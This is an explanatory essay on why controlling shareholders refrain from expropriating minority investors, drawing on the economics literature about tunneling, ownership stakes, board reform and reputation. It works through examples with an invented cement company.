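# Why controlling owners refrain from expropriating minority investors

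## What is a controlling owner, and what can one take?

In most of the world, a company that sells shares to the public has one shareholder, family or group whose votes decide what the company does. This owner is called the controller. The other shareholders are minority investors, even where their shares add up to more than the controller's.

Economists long thought of the large American corporation as Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described it in 1932, with many small shareholders and professional managers who answered to none of them. In *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998) studied the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 mostly rich economies and found few such firms outside the countries with very good shareholder protection. Most of the companies had a controller, usually a family or the state. They counted anyone with more than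 20% of the votes as a controller, since that is usually enough to control a company's decisions, and repeated the count at 10%. In *Corporate Control around the World*, Aminadav and Papaioannou (2016) traced the ultimate owners of more than 40,000 listed firms in 127 countries and also found large differences in the type of control.

### Votes and money

The Brandt family founded Norvale Cement, an invented company, and still holds 30 of every 100 shares. The family's shares carry three votes each and everyone else's carry one, so the Brandts cast 90 of every 160 votes. Their cash-flow stake, the fraction of profits and dividends they own, is 30% (α = 0.3 in economists' notation). Their control rights, the fraction of votes they hold, are 56%.

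Shares with extra votes can create this gap, and so can a pyramid, in which the controller holds one company through another. In the mid-1990s Peter Munk, the founder, chairman and chief executive of the Canadian mining company Barrick Gold, had 79.7% of the votes but only 7.3% of the capital in a holding company called Horsham. Horsham in turn owned 16.3% of Barrick, so Munk's cash-flow stake in Barrick through this chain was about 1.2% (7.3% of 16.3%). Horsham's block is too small for Barrick to count as having a controller under the 20% rule, but La Porta and colleagues think Munk plainly was one. Bill Gates had no such gap at the time, with 23.7% of both the votes and the shares of Microsoft.

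According to *Corporate Governance in Asia* (Claessens and Fan, 2002), the typical listed company in Asia belongs to a group that one family runs through pyramids and cross-shareholdings (companies in the group own shares in one another). In Thailand, however, almost 80% of controlling owners use neither.

### Ways of taking

Expropriation is any transfer of company value to the controller at the minority investors' expense, legal or not. Suppose the Brandts also own a trucking firm, Brandt Haulage, and share it with nobody. The main methods are then open to them:

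- Norvale can pay Brandt Haulage more than the market rate to move its cement, or sell it a quarry for less than the quarry is worth.
- Norvale can lend the family money at a low rate of interest, or with little prospect of seeing it again.
- Norvale can issue new shares to the family alone, below their value, which shrinks everyone else's slice of the company (a dilutive issue).
- Norvale can pay the Brandts far more as managers than it would pay anyone else for the same work.

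In *Law and Tunneling*, Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello (2011) sort such methods by what the controller takes, comparing the firm to a grove of apple trees. Inflated haulage bills and salaries take some of this year's apples. Selling a quarry cheaply takes trees and all their future crops, and the remaining trees may also produce less without them. A dilutive share issue takes ownership of the grove but leaves the trees in place. The differences matter to a minority investor because a family can stop padding the haulage bill next year but is unlikely to return the quarry.

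The word "tunneling" comes from the Czech Republic, where people used it to describe controlling owners who removed a company's assets as if through an underground tunnel. Strictly, it means expropriation by moving assets or profits out of the company. Atanasov and colleagues extend it to dilutive share issues, in which no assets or profits leave the company.

Much of this is lawful, even in rich countries. *Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) describes court cases from Western Europe in which minority investors sued and lost. In one, the Peronnet family, which controlled a French company, set up a firm of its own that borrowed money, built a warehouse, leased it to the company and repaid the loan out of the rent. The French court saw a legitimate business purpose, since the company's sales had grown, and did not consider whether the rent was fair. In a German case, Volkswagen,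 which held 75% of the carmaker Audi, bought out a small shareholder at 145 marks a share. Two weeks later it paid a bank 220 marks a share for a 14% block. Germany's Supreme Court refused to hear the small shareholder's complaint.

Private benefits of control is the wider term. It covers everything of value that a controller gets from the company and the other shareholders do not share, so it takes in the pleasure of running the place as well as the proceeds of tunneling. One can get a rough idea of their size by comparing shares that pay the same dividend but carry different votes. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *A Survey of Corporate Governance*, report that the shares with more votes sold for 6.5% more in Sweden, 45.5% more in Israel and 82% more in Milan. Buyers do not pay 82% extra for the right to attend meetings. (Money can also flow the other way, when a controller puts private funds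 into the company, which economists call propping.)

### The basic sum

If Norvale overpays Brandt Haulage by 100, the Brandt family gains 100 through the trucking firm but loses 30 as its share of the reduction in Norvale's profit. The family's net gain is 70, which equals the minority investors' loss.

Diverting money also has costs, such as lawyers, intermediary companies and the risk of a lawsuit. If these come to 20, the family nets 50, the minority investors still lose 70, and 20 is wasted. The Brandts are better off leaving the money alone only if the cost exceeds 70. For a controller with Munk's 1.2% stake, that threshold would be almost 99.

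La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues, in *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation* (2002), write the same sum in general form. For each unit of profit the controller receives

U = α(1 − s) + s − c(k, s)

where s is the fraction of profit the controller diverts, k is the quality of shareholder protection, and c is the fraction of profit that goes to waste in the diverting. The first term is the controller's share of what is left for dividends, and the other two are the takings less their cost. If Norvale earns 1,000 and the Brandts divert a tenth of it, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 − c, or 0.37 − c, against 0.30 if they take nothing. The difference is 0.07 of 1,000, which is the 70 from before, less the cost.

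The law affects this model through k. Legal protection means both the strength of investors' rights on paper and how well courts and regulators enforce them, and in this model it makes taking more wasteful. *Investor protection and corporate governance* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues, 2000) describes this as a less efficient "expropriation technology". With no protection, controllers keep the profits. With some, they have to route money through intermediary companies they set up, which is still profitable. With very good protection, they can do little more than overpay themselves and give jobs to relatives, and after a point they may as well pay dividends.

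Changes in the law can have large financial effects. In 2002, Bulgaria restricted dilutive share issues and freezeouts, in which a controller forces minority investors to sell. In *How Does Law Affect Finance?*, Atanasov, Ciccotello and Gyoshev found that freezeout offer prices then quadrupled relative to their benchmark. Tobin's Q, the market value of a company divided by the book value of its assets, rose sharply for the firms most at risk. But the law seldom prevents every form of expropriation. Even in the United States, Atanasov and colleagues judge that the rules block crude schemes but often let complicated ones through. So the law cannot fully explain why controlling owners show restraint, especially where it is weak.

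### The puzzle

Shleifer and Vishny point out that once people have bought newly issued shares, their investment is sunk and the managers no longer need them. Workers can threaten to quit and suppliers can stop delivering, but shareholders have nothing similar to withhold. A minority investor can sell, but only to someone who will then be in the same position.

By the calculation above, investors in a country with weak courts should expect to lose nearly everything and should pay almost nothing for shares. Something close to this happened in Russia in the early 1990s. Shleifer and Vishny cite estimates that privatised Russian manufacturers sold for about $100 per employee, compared with a value of about $100,000 for Western firms. Russian living standards were around a tenth of Western ones, which accounts for a factor of ten and leaves a discount of 99%. Fear of the state and bad management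 explain part of the discount, but managers' ability to take profits and assets for themselves seems to have mattered just as much.

Most countries were not like Russia. In 2000 Armando Gomes, an economist who modelled how reputation might substitute for law, noted that shares held by minority investors were worth on average more than 40% of national product in a sample of 49 countries. Many of those countries protected investors poorly, so the puzzle was why anyone had bought the shares.

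The 40% is an average, and countries with strong legal protection and big stock markets pull it up. The 49-country sample comes from *Legal Determinants of External Finance* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues, 1997), which shows that countries with poorer protection have smaller and narrower capital markets. But those markets still exist, which is enough to create the puzzle. *The Strongest Capital Markets are in Common Law Countries* (1997), a summary of the study by NBER, the American research organisation that circulated it, reports that the largest companies can raise outside capital (money from investors or lenders, not from the company or its controller) wherever they are based. Smaller companies depend heavily on the law. Big companies in weak-law countries must therefore have some other way of reassuring investors. In the valuation paper, La Porta and colleagues suggest public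 scrutiny, reputation-building, foreign shareholders and listings on foreign exchanges.

Investors are sometimes just foolish. Millions of Russians, for example, bought shares in MMM, a company that spent the proceeds on television advertising and paid early investors with later investors' money. Shleifer and Vishny take foolishness seriously as an explanation for why people invest, and cite evidence that companies tend to issue shares when the market overvalues them. But they doubt that investors in general keep buying securities that managers can make worthless. Investors' optimism would be unlikely to survive decades of total loss.

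### What might hold a controller back

If neither the law nor gullibility accounts for all of it, some controllers must have reasons of their own to leave money in the company or share it out. The candidates are these:

- The controller's own stake means that part of whatever he takes was already his.
- A company that will want outside capital next year has a reason to treat this year's investors decently.
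- Reputation, meaning what investors believe about a controller's future conduct from his past conduct, affects the price they will pay for his shares.
- Dividends go to all shareholders in proportion, and cash that has left the company in this way is no longer there to divert.
- Newspapers can embarrass a controller in front of people whose opinion he values.
- Tax authorities want their cut of the profits, so they have their own motive to stop profits from vanishing.
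- Social norms may make taking shameful, or simply something that a person of a certain standing does not do.

Behind this list lie different mechanisms that writers often run together, and Norvale can help to pull them apart.

Taking can be less profitable than investing. Suppose Norvale has 100 in cash and could build a kiln that will return 400. The Brandts can divert the 100 now, or build the kiln and collect 30% of 400, which is 120, so they build. This restraint doesn't depend on investors detecting diversion or on Norvale needing to raise money again. It depends on growth opportunities, which are investments that would earn more than they cost, and for a family with a 30% stake they must earn a lot more. If the kiln would return only 200, the family's share would be 60, and the Brandts would take the cash unless diverting it cost more than 40. The protection is also limited, because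 once the good kiln has paid off, Norvale holds 400, and the Brandts can again weigh diverting that money against collecting their 30% of it.

Taking from minority investors can make future capital unavailable. If the kiln instead costs 300 and Norvale still has only 100, the other 200 has to come from investors or lenders. They will refuse, or demand very tough terms, if they have seen Norvale overpay Brandt Haulage. The family therefore holds back so that it can raise the money. This restraint lasts as long as the family wants other people's money and those people can see how it behaves. It does not apply when a company can pay for its own kilns, however good the kilns are.

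Third parties can punish taking. A tax inspector or a newspaper editor has put nothing into Norvale and will not be asked for anything, yet either can make trouble for the Brandts, and can do so when there is no kiln to build and no share to sell. Whether they do depends on their noticing, caring and having some way to hurt. (A court is a third party as well, but its threat is already in the sum, as part of the cost of diverting.)

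Good investment opportunities and the need to raise money both restrain a controlling owner, and in real companies they tend to appear and disappear together. A firm with good projects usually needs money to build them. When its prospects collapse, investing no longer earns the controller more than taking, and he loses much of his reason to court investors at about the same time. If he behaves well in a boom and badly in a slump, we therefore can't tell which restraint was holding him. Two other cases are more informative. If a company has excellent projects and plenty of its own cash, the wish for future capital cannot be what protects the minority investors. If a controller has no projects left and needs no one's money but still pays the minority investors their share, only the cost of diverting, the threat of punishment or his own scruples could explain it.

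## How far does the controller's own stake restrain taking?

Someone who owns all of a company gains nothing by taking its money, because the money is already hers. She may still spend it on things she enjoys, but she pays for them entirely with her own money. Jensen and Meckling (1976) asked in *Theory of the Firm* what changes when she sells some of her shares but keeps running the company.

In their example, the owner keeps 95% of the company. A dollar of the company's money spent on thicker carpets, or on supplies from a friend's firm, now costs her 95 cents, and the new shareholders pay the other 5. So she buys a little more of these things than before, until the last dollar spent is worth only 95 cents to her. In general, each dollar spent this way costs an owner with a stake of α α dollars, which is why overpaying Brandt Haulage by 100 cost the Brandts 30.

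Buyers expect a founder to take more perks once she owns less of the company, so they pay less for her shares. Suppose Norvale was worth 1,000 when the Brandt family owned all of it, and buyers expect the family's perks to reduce that to 900. They will pay 630 for 70% of the shares. The family ends up with 630 in cash and shares worth 270, so it bears the whole loss of 100, though it also enjoys the perks. This gives a founder a reason to keep a large stake, or to let outsiders monitor her, before she sells. Once she has sold, the discount no longer affects what she does, because Jensen and Meckling assume a single round of financing.

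Unlike perks such as carpets, cash doesn't become less appealing as a controller takes more of it. If stealing it costs a constant share of each dollar, the controller will therefore take either nothing or everything. To show how a bigger stake gradually reduces the taking of cash, a model needs a cost per dollar that rises with the amount taken.

### How much the controller takes

Simon Johnson, Peter Boone, Alasdair Breach and Eric Friedman published a model of this kind in 2000, and Friedman, Johnson and Mitton (2003), in *Propping and Tunneling*, restate it. The company has retained earnings of I. The controller takes an amount S, and the company invests the remaining I − S. Each unit it invests brings back R units, so R = 1.2 means a profit of 20%. The controller picks S to make the following as large as possible:

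αR(I − S) + S − S²/2k

The first term is his share of what the investment brings back, the second is what he takes, and the third is what the taking costs him. The letter k measures how easy the law makes it. (In the formula from La Porta and colleagues in the previous section, a high k meant strong protection. Here it means weak protection.)

Consider one more unit of taking. It gives him 1. It costs him αR, his share of what that unit would have brought back, and it raises the cost of diversion by S/k. He goes on until 1 = αR + S/k, which rearranges to

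S = k(1 − αR)

Because the cost depends on the square of S, the first unit costs almost nothing and doubling the takings quadruples the cost. This is plausible if controllers use easy methods, such as padding a haulage bill, before harder ones. With this cost function, k is the amount that a controller with no stake would take, because beyond k another unit costs more than it brings in.

With k = 40, R = 1.2 and earnings of 100 to start with, the results are:

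| Controller's stake | Amount taken | Cost of taking it | Minority investors' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30.4 | 11.6 | 29.2 |
| 50% | 16 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 0.03 | 0.4 |

The controller stops taking at a stake of about 83%, where αR = 1. Friedman and colleagues assume that αR never exceeds 1, but it easily could. It was 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for the kiln in the previous section that turned 100 into 400, and the Brandts took nothing.

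A stake and a good court partly substitute for each other. Ten more points of stake reduce taking by 4.8 when k is 40 but by only 2.4 when k is 20, so a stake should matter most where the law is weakest. (Taking also rises when R falls, which is why the model first appeared in work on the Asian crisis.)

In the model, the controller holds back only because he bears part of the loss his taking causes. His reputation has no effect, and investors have no later period in which to refuse him money. They never observe R, so they can't tell theft from a poor return. The model also makes one assumption that favors minority investors, which is that the controller can take money before the company invests it but cannot take the proceeds.

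Even so, the stakes controllers usually hold restrain taking only modestly. A stake of α reduces taking by a fraction αR, whatever the value of k. Among the large companies that La Porta and colleagues studied, the average controller held 29% of the cash-flow rights. With R = 1.2, a stake of that size reduces taking by 35%.

### What investors pay for a larger stake

Researchers can seldom observe how much a controller takes, but they can observe share prices. If controllers with larger stakes take less, outsiders should pay more for shares in their companies.

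La Porta and colleagues tested this in their valuation paper on 539 companies from 27 rich economies, using data mostly from 1995 and 1996. They took each country's 20 largest non-financial companies that had a controller, meaning someone with more than 10% of the votes (Israel had only 19). They compared Tobin's Q with the controller's stake, allowing for sales growth and for how well the country's law protects shareholders. Where a company had several classes of shares, they used the price of the most widely traded class, which usually has fewer votes, so its price is closer to what the company is worth to an outsider.

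Q was between 0.016 and 0.05 higher when the controller's stake was 30% rather than 20%, depending on the country's law and on how La Porta and colleagues measured it. That is at most 4% of the typical Q, which was about 1.27. A company in a common-law country, where the law descends from England's, had a Q about 0.28 higher than a similar company in a civil-law country. La Porta and colleagues call the effect of the stake small. The estimated effect was larger where investor protection was weaker, as the model predicts, but the difference was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

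A small effect may still be consistent with the theory. The invented numbers above imply a rise of 0.058 for the same ten points. The closeness is luck, since k = 40 was made up, but the example shows that ten points of stake should not be expected to change much.

### More shares usually bring more votes

La Porta and colleagues may also have found so little because a larger stake makes a controller harder to remove. A controller with 15% of the votes has to worry about a rival bidder or a revolt at the shareholders' meeting, while one with 51% does not and can treat the other shareholders worse. Economists call this entrenchment. In 1988 Randall Morck, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny found that the value of American companies first rose with their managers' ownership and then fell. In a model René Stulz published the same year, value falls because managers have enough votes to block takeovers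 that would have raised it.

If a large stake both restrains and entrenches a controller, comparing share prices with stakes shows only the net effect. Separating the two effects requires companies where the controller's voting and cash-flow stakes diverge. La Porta and colleagues had few of these. Their average controller held 39% of the votes, only ten percentage points more than the average cash-flow stake, and adding this gap to their analysis produced no clear result.

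East Asia is a better place to look, because families there often hold companies through pyramids. Claessens, Djankov and colleagues (2002), in *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings*, used 1996 data on 1,301 listed companies in Hong Kong, Indonesia, South Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand. They left out Japan, where ownership is mostly dispersed, along with financial companies and regulated utilities. For each company, they traced the largest shareholder's stake and votes up the chain of ownership. They multiplied the stakes, as with Munk and Barrick, but set the share of votes equal to the smallest holding in the chain, so a family with 11% of a company that owns 21% of another has 11% of the votes in the lower one.

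They measured value by the ratio of market value to book value, which is close to Tobin's Q. The stake and the extra votes had opposite effects:

- A stake larger by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between companies, went with a ratio higher by 0.091, or 6.4% of the average.
- A gap between votes and stake larger by one standard deviation went with a ratio lower by 0.076, or 5.3%.

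The Brandts' triple-vote shares open a gap of 26 points between the family's votes and its stake. At the estimated 0.0103 a point, Norvale's ratio would be about 0.27 lower than if the family had 30% of both, a difference of nearly a fifth of the average ratio. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that each point has the same effect and most companies in the sample have smaller gaps. Most of the reduction seems to come from large gaps. Companies with a gap above about 15 points had a ratio lower by roughly 0.126, while a smaller gap had no clear effect.

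This is a fairly good reply to the entrenchment objection. When a controller buys ordinary shares, his votes and his stake rise together, so the gap between them stays the same. In these companies, value still rose on average with the controller's stake, so the restraint outweighed the entrenchment. However, companies whose largest owner held 41–50% were worth less than those at 36–40%, and value fell again above 55%.

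The explanation from American takeovers doesn't fit the Asian discount very well either, because hostile bids were rare in these economies and controllers had little need of extra votes to fend them off. Claessens and colleagues think the discount more likely comes from private benefits and transfers to the controller's other firms. The discount was clearest in family-controlled companies. It was not significant where the controller was itself a company or financial institution with dispersed owners, perhaps because the controller's managers have fewer ways to route money to themselves.

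A larger stake went with higher company value in six of the eight economies, clearly in five. In Singapore a larger stake went with lower value, but only because of state-controlled companies. A wider gap between the controller's votes and stake went with lower value in all eight economies, clearly in four.

### Owners choose their stakes

None of this is direct evidence of expropriation. Jensen and Meckling thought that the most important effect of a smaller stake was probably on effort, since an owner who keeps less of the profit has less reason to look for new ventures and take on the trouble of running them. A family with half the shares may work harder than one with a tenth, and investors would pay more for that too. Claessens and colleagues found similar results in companies managed by the controlling family and in those with unrelated managers. This is only weak evidence against effort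 being the whole explanation, because a family can also push hired managers to work harder.

A more serious problem is that controlling owners choose how large a stake to keep. A founder who expects her company to flourish may hold on to her shares, and the market may value the company highly for the same reason. Larger stakes would then accompany higher valuations even if the stake had no effect on her conduct. Both studies adjust for sales growth, but that is a crude measure of what a founder knows about her company.

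Causation could also run from price to ownership. Claessens and colleagues consider a controller who thinks his shares are overpriced. He sells some of them, keeps his votes through a pyramid, and the price later falls to a sensible level. The gap between his votes and his stake would then appear to have lowered the company's value. They find this unlikely because ownership changes slowly, and La Porta and colleagues use the same stability to justify treating stakes as given by a company's history. Stability is good evidence against quick trading, but founders may have based their stakes on the company's prospects and then kept them for decades.

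The law also affects the size of controllers' stakes. Controllers held 32% on average in the civil-law countries and 25% in the common-law ones, so a comparison across countries may confuse the effect of the stake with that of the law. When La Porta and colleagues compared each controller's stake only with the average in the same country, the effect survived, but at about the 10% level of significance, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that strong about one time in ten. Artyom Durnev and E. Han Kim also found that companies with larger controlling stakes were better governed, though their controllers had chosen their stakes too.

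### Korea's board reform

A change in the law can avoid part of this problem, because it applies to controllers who did not choose it. Before the Asian crisis, most Korean companies had no outside directors. In 1999 Korea began requiring large companies to fill at least half of their board seats with outsiders and to set up an audit committee with two-thirds outsiders. The reform did not change controllers' stakes but made taking harder, which lowers k in the model. If investors thought controllers were taking money, share prices should have risen most at the companies where controllers had the most to gain from taking it.

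In *Why Does Corporate Governance Affect Firm Value*, Black, Jang and colleagues (2015) studied the chaebol, Korea's family-controlled business groups, to identify the companies whose controlling families could gain by shifting profit to other firms in the group. Chaebol firms trade heavily with one another. For each company, the study compared the family's stake with its stakes in the company's trading partners within the group, and weighted the difference by the volume of trade. Where the family owned a larger share of the partners, it stood to gain from prices that favoured them. Hyundai Motor, for example, paid Glovis, which the controlling family wholly owned, for the exclusive job of delivering its cars.

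News of the reform came out between June and August 1999, when the expected threshold was 1 trillion won in assets, or about $1 billion. (The final law set it at 2 trillion.) Black and colleagues compared 54 companies just above the expected threshold with 43 just below it:

- In the 19 chaebol companies whose families had reason to tunnel, shares rose by 28–32% relative to those of the smaller companies.
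- In the 16 chaebol companies whose families had no such reason, the relative gain was at most about 11% and not distinguishable from zero.
- In the 19 large companies outside the major chaebol, it was at most about 14%, again not distinguishable from zero.

Nineteen companies is a small sample, and share prices in the summer of 1999 reflect what investors expected, which may differ from what the boards then did. Later data support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Trading with their families' other firms did less harm to the value and profits of better-governed companies, which suggests fairer prices, though these companies did not trade less with those firms. Outside directors can make prices fairer when they have the power to refuse such deals. SK Telecom gave its outside directors that power early. In 1998 they considered 12 of these deals, approved four unchanged, approved six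 after changes and rejected two.

The families owned an average of 10.6% of the companies where they had reason to tunnel and 20.2% of the chaebol companies where they did not. Yet the family's stake in a company did not by itself predict whether the shares would rise. Predicting that also required knowing what the family owned on the other side of the company's deals.

The model can accommodate this. If the reform lowers k by 10 and R is 1.2, taking falls by 8.7 at a stake of 10.6% and by 7.6 at a stake of 20.2%, which is hardly a difference. But this assumes that the controller keeps everything he takes. Suppose instead that he moves the money into a firm of which he owns only a fraction β. Each unit he moves is then worth β to him, and the solution becomes

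S = k(β − αR)

The Brandts own 30% of Norvale and all of Brandt Haulage, and they take 25.6 from Norvale. With the same stake in Norvale but only 40% of Brandt Haulage, they would take 1.6, and with 36% or less of Brandt Haulage they would take nothing.

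## When does the need for more outside money restrain taking?

Many controllers need to raise outside money more than once, and investors who have seen a controller take from minority investors may refuse to fund him again. The models in the previous section leave this out because they have no later period in which investors can refuse. Economists analyse the problem as repeated dealing, and the simplest version compares the gain from a single theft with the income from many years of honesty.

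### One theft against many years

Suppose the Brandts can have Norvale overpay Brandt Haulage by 100 this year. They lose 30 through their own Norvale shares and spend 10 on lawyers and intermediary companies, so their net gain is G = 60. Afterwards, nobody funds Norvale again. If the family deals honestly, investors keep funding projects that Norvale could not otherwise afford, and these bring the family v = 10 a year after the investors have had their return.

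The 10 a year starts next year, and the family values money less the longer it has to wait. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of money a year from now. With δ = 0.9, next year's 10 is worth 9 today, the following year's is worth 8.1, and so on. The whole series adds up to δv/(1 − δ), so honesty pays when

G ≤ δv/(1 − δ)

With v = 10 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9/0.1, or 90. The family would give up 90 to gain 60 by stealing, so it doesn't steal. It faces the same choice next year and makes it the same way. If the family could ever net more than 90 from a single theft, investors should not trust it.

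Now suppose that each year there is only an even chance that the dealing continues. Next year's 10 is then worth 10 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 4.5, and the whole future is worth 4.5/0.55, or about 8, so the theft pays easily. It still pays if the chance of continuing is nine in ten, because the future is then worth about 43, which is less than 60.

Legal protection lowers G. If better courts raised the family's costs from 10 to 40, G would fall to 30, and the family would do better by staying honest even if the projects brought in only 3.4 a year. A court too weak to stop a theft can therefore still reduce the gain enough that the fear of losing investors deters the family. A larger cash-flow stake also lowers G.

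### What the sum takes for granted

The need for outside money restrains taking only if investors can see the taking. If they had only a 50% chance of noticing the haulage bill, the family's expected loss would be 45, and the family would steal.

To deter the family from stealing, investors also have to remember a theft and stay away for eleven years. If they came back after ten, the family would lose about 59 by stealing, which is slightly too little to deter it.

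A refusal to fund Norvale is hard to keep up, because the investors it asks for money in five years may not be the ones it expropriated. New investors have lost nothing to Norvale, so they have a reason to refuse only if they expect to be expropriated too. That expectation can sustain itself. A controller whom nobody will fund next year has no reason to be honest this year, so each investor is right to refuse if all the others do. But if the others are about to fund him again, he has something to lose, and lending to him becomes fairly safe.

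The need for outside money restrains a controller only if he is patient. With G at 60 and v at 10, theft is profitable for anyone who discounts the future at more than about 17% a year. An owner who faces bankruptcy, or who expects the government to seize the company, may well discount it that heavily.

Finally, the 10 a year must depend on outside capital. If Norvale could pay for half of its projects from its own profits, a theft would cost the family only 5 a year, worth 45 today, and the family would steal.

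### A known last round

Suppose everyone knows that Norvale will build its last outside-funded kiln in year ten. Once investors have paid for it, the family has no further funding to lose, so it takes what it can. Investors foresee this and refuse to pay for the year-ten kiln. That makes year nine the last round, and the same reasoning applies to it and to each earlier year, so nobody funds Norvale at all.

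Shleifer and Vishny call this a backward recursion problem, and point out that it doesn't need a fixed date. It is enough that investors can foresee some point at which being able to raise money will be worth less to the manager than what he has promised to pay. An end that might come in any year is different. It makes the future worth less, as in the example with the even chance, but there is always some future left to lose. (Gomes's model avoids the collapse in another way, by making investors unsure what kind of controller they face.)

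Companies often have a foreseeable last round of fundraising. A young firm needs outside money for a few years, until its plants are running and it can pay for its own growth. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that reputation is surely an important reason why firms can raise money but probably not the whole explanation. They cite Douglas Diamond's model of corporate borrowing, in which reputation works alongside other protections that stop managers from removing assets.

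### Lending to governments

The argument about future capital comes from research on loans to governments. A court can sometimes seize a company's assets, but it can seldom do much to a country. Aguiar and Amador (2013) note in their review, *Sovereign Debt*, that lessons from this research often apply to private credit where enforcement is imperfect.

Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, ask why poor countries repay foreign banks at all. They imagine a country with alternating good and bad years, which borrows to feed its people in the bad years and repays in the good ones. The government could refuse to repay and let people consume more that year, but lenders would then cut the country off, and it would have to get through every later bad year without loans. The gain from defaulting rises with the size of the debt,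 but the loss from being cut off does not. Lenders should therefore lend no more than the amount at which the two are equal. The 90 in the Norvale example is the same kind of limit.

In this example, a country whose income swings more widely can borrow more, because exclusion from borrowing would hurt it more. When the swings are unpredictable, wider swings could raise or lower the amount it can borrow, because a run of bad years can leave it owing money when it is least able to pay. Lenders then have to tell bad luck from mismanagement so they can postpone the debt in the first case and refuse in the second. Norvale's investors face a similar difficulty because a slump in cement and a padded haulage bill both show up as low profits.

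Eaton and Gersovitz also saw that the threat of losing access to credit fails against a country that plans to borrow for a while and never again. Such a country will repudiate its debt as soon as it has to pay back more than it receives, so sensible lenders won't lend to it at all. They suspected that fast-growing countries might also have less incentive to repay, since a country that has become rich may not need to borrow again. This complicates the view that growth opportunities protect minority investors, because good projects make a company want outside capital now but also shorten the time until it no longer needs any.

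Charging a higher interest rate is not a substitute for refusing to lend. A borrower who does not intend to repay does not care what rate he is charged, and another loan increases the amount he can default on.

### The borrower who saves

Bulow and Rogoff (1989) argued in *Sovereign Debt* that a reputation for repayment cannot support lending to governments, and that creditors need direct sanctions. Their objection concerns what a government can do with the money it keeps by not repaying.

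A country that alternates between good and bad years borrows 100 in each bad year at 10% interest and repays 110 in each good one. If it defaults in a good year, it can put 90.9 of the 110 into a foreign bank at the same 10%. A year later the deposit has grown to 100, the amount a new loan would have brought. If it repeats the deposit every good year, it gets the same 100 in every bad year at a cost of 90.9 instead of 110, so it loses nothing even if the lenders refuse to deal with it forever.

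Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in an earlier version of the paper, proved this for almost any pattern of loans and repayments. At some point the debt comes close to its maximum as a share of the country's future income. If the country stops paying then, it can use part of the money it would have paid as an advance deposit with other investors, who provide the same help in bad years. Lenders foresee that the country would be better off doing this, so they never lend. Eaton and Gersovitz had considered such savings but thought that creditors might confiscate assets held abroad. Bulow and Rogoff see this as conceding their point, because confiscation is a legal sanction and does not depend on reputation.

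The objection applies to controllers too. Suppose the Brandts' 10 a year comes from kilns that cost 50 each and return 65 a year later, of which investors take 55. The family steals its 60, spends 50 on a kiln of its own, and pockets the other 10. Each year after that, the family collects 65, spends 50 on the next kiln, and keeps 15. The theft is now worth 10 plus nine times 15, or 145, against 90 for honesty, because the family can keep building kilns without investors and no longer has to share the return.

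That result depends on the kilns being cheap compared with what the family can take. If each kiln had cost 200 and still brought the family 10, the stolen 60 would have needed twelve years to grow enough to buy one, at the family's own discount rate of about 11%. The kiln would then bring in 30 a year (the family's 10 and the 20 that investors would have taken). That makes the theft worth about 80 today, slightly less than honesty would be worth. So the need for outside capital restrains a controller most when his projects are large and he can take little at any one time. It restrains him least in a cash-rich company with modest plans.

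### Replies to the objection

Several economists have tried to rescue reputation, and their replies suit controlling owners unequally well.

A defaulter who saves must trust whoever holds the savings. Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, point out that Bulow and Rogoff let the country's new partners make binding promises but not the country, whereas in their own model nobody can. If a rival lender deals with a country that has defaulted and not made amends, the country later cheats the rival, and the other lenders encourage it to. Rivals foresee this and stay away. This reply is persuasive for lending between governments, but it helps Norvale's investors little, because a family that strips a company in a country with weak courts can keep the proceeds in a country with strong ones, where a bank has to return the money.

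Low interest rates can also discourage default. In the example with the alternating years, the defaulter gains because borrowing costs 10% and saving earns 10%. At an interest rate of zero, it would either repay 100 or deposit 100, so defaulting would gain it nothing. Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2006), in *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt*, show that if no borrower in an economy can commit to repay, interest rates can settle low enough to make repayment worthwhile. In their simplest case, the rate must be no higher than the rate at which borrowers' debt limits grow, so that borrowers can always meet old debts by issuing new ones. Bulow and Rogoff had ruled this out by assuming that a country's whole future income has a finite value. But low interest rates do not make stolen money less useful to the Brandts, who can invest it in kilns that return 30% instead of depositing it in a bank.

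A controller who steals may also lose something other than funding. Hellwig and Lorenzoni cite work by Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe in which a defaulter also loses its good reputation in other dealings. For the Brandts, these might be with quarry owners who sell to Norvale on credit, or with a foreign firm considering a joint venture. Bulow and Rogoff had allowed for this possibility, but argued that the country could then borrow only as much as it would lose in those other dealings by defaulting. For a controller, Cole and Kehoe's reply is probably the best of the replies, since a family that builds its own kilns still needs suppliers and partners. However, this restraint is different from the need for outside capital and could outlast it.

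### Whether investors stay away

The history of government defaults suggests that lenders seldom shut a borrower out permanently. According to Aguiar and Amador, most countries that can borrow abroad have defaulted at least once, and repeated default is the norm. In a sample of 90 defaults from 1989 to 2005, settlement took eight years on average, and studies put investors' average losses at roughly 30 to 40%.

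Kletzer and Wright explain that a threat of permanent exclusion is hard to believe because both sides would be better off agreeing to a fresh start. In their model, lenders suspend the defaulter only until it makes a payment large enough to give them the gains from starting again. This deters default as effectively as permanent exclusion would. In the Norvale example, eight years without funding would cost the Brandts about 51, which is not enough to prevent a theft of 60. The penalty would be enough if they also had to pay investors a little over 20 at the end of the eight years.

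Bulow and Rogoff doubted that creditors could manage even a temporary boycott by themselves, because each has to know how long the others will wait. They also cited historical studies in which a country's past repayments seemed to have little effect on whether it could borrow. Countries usually did have to settle old defaults before they got new loans, but Bulow and Rogoff attributed this to the old creditors' legal rights. Reputation may also recover without a settlement. In Amador and Phelan's model (*Reputation and Sovereign Default*, 2021), lenders cannot tell whether a government is the kind that never defaults or the kind that defaults when it suits it. Its reputation improves with each year since its last default until a "graduation date", after which more years without default add nothing.

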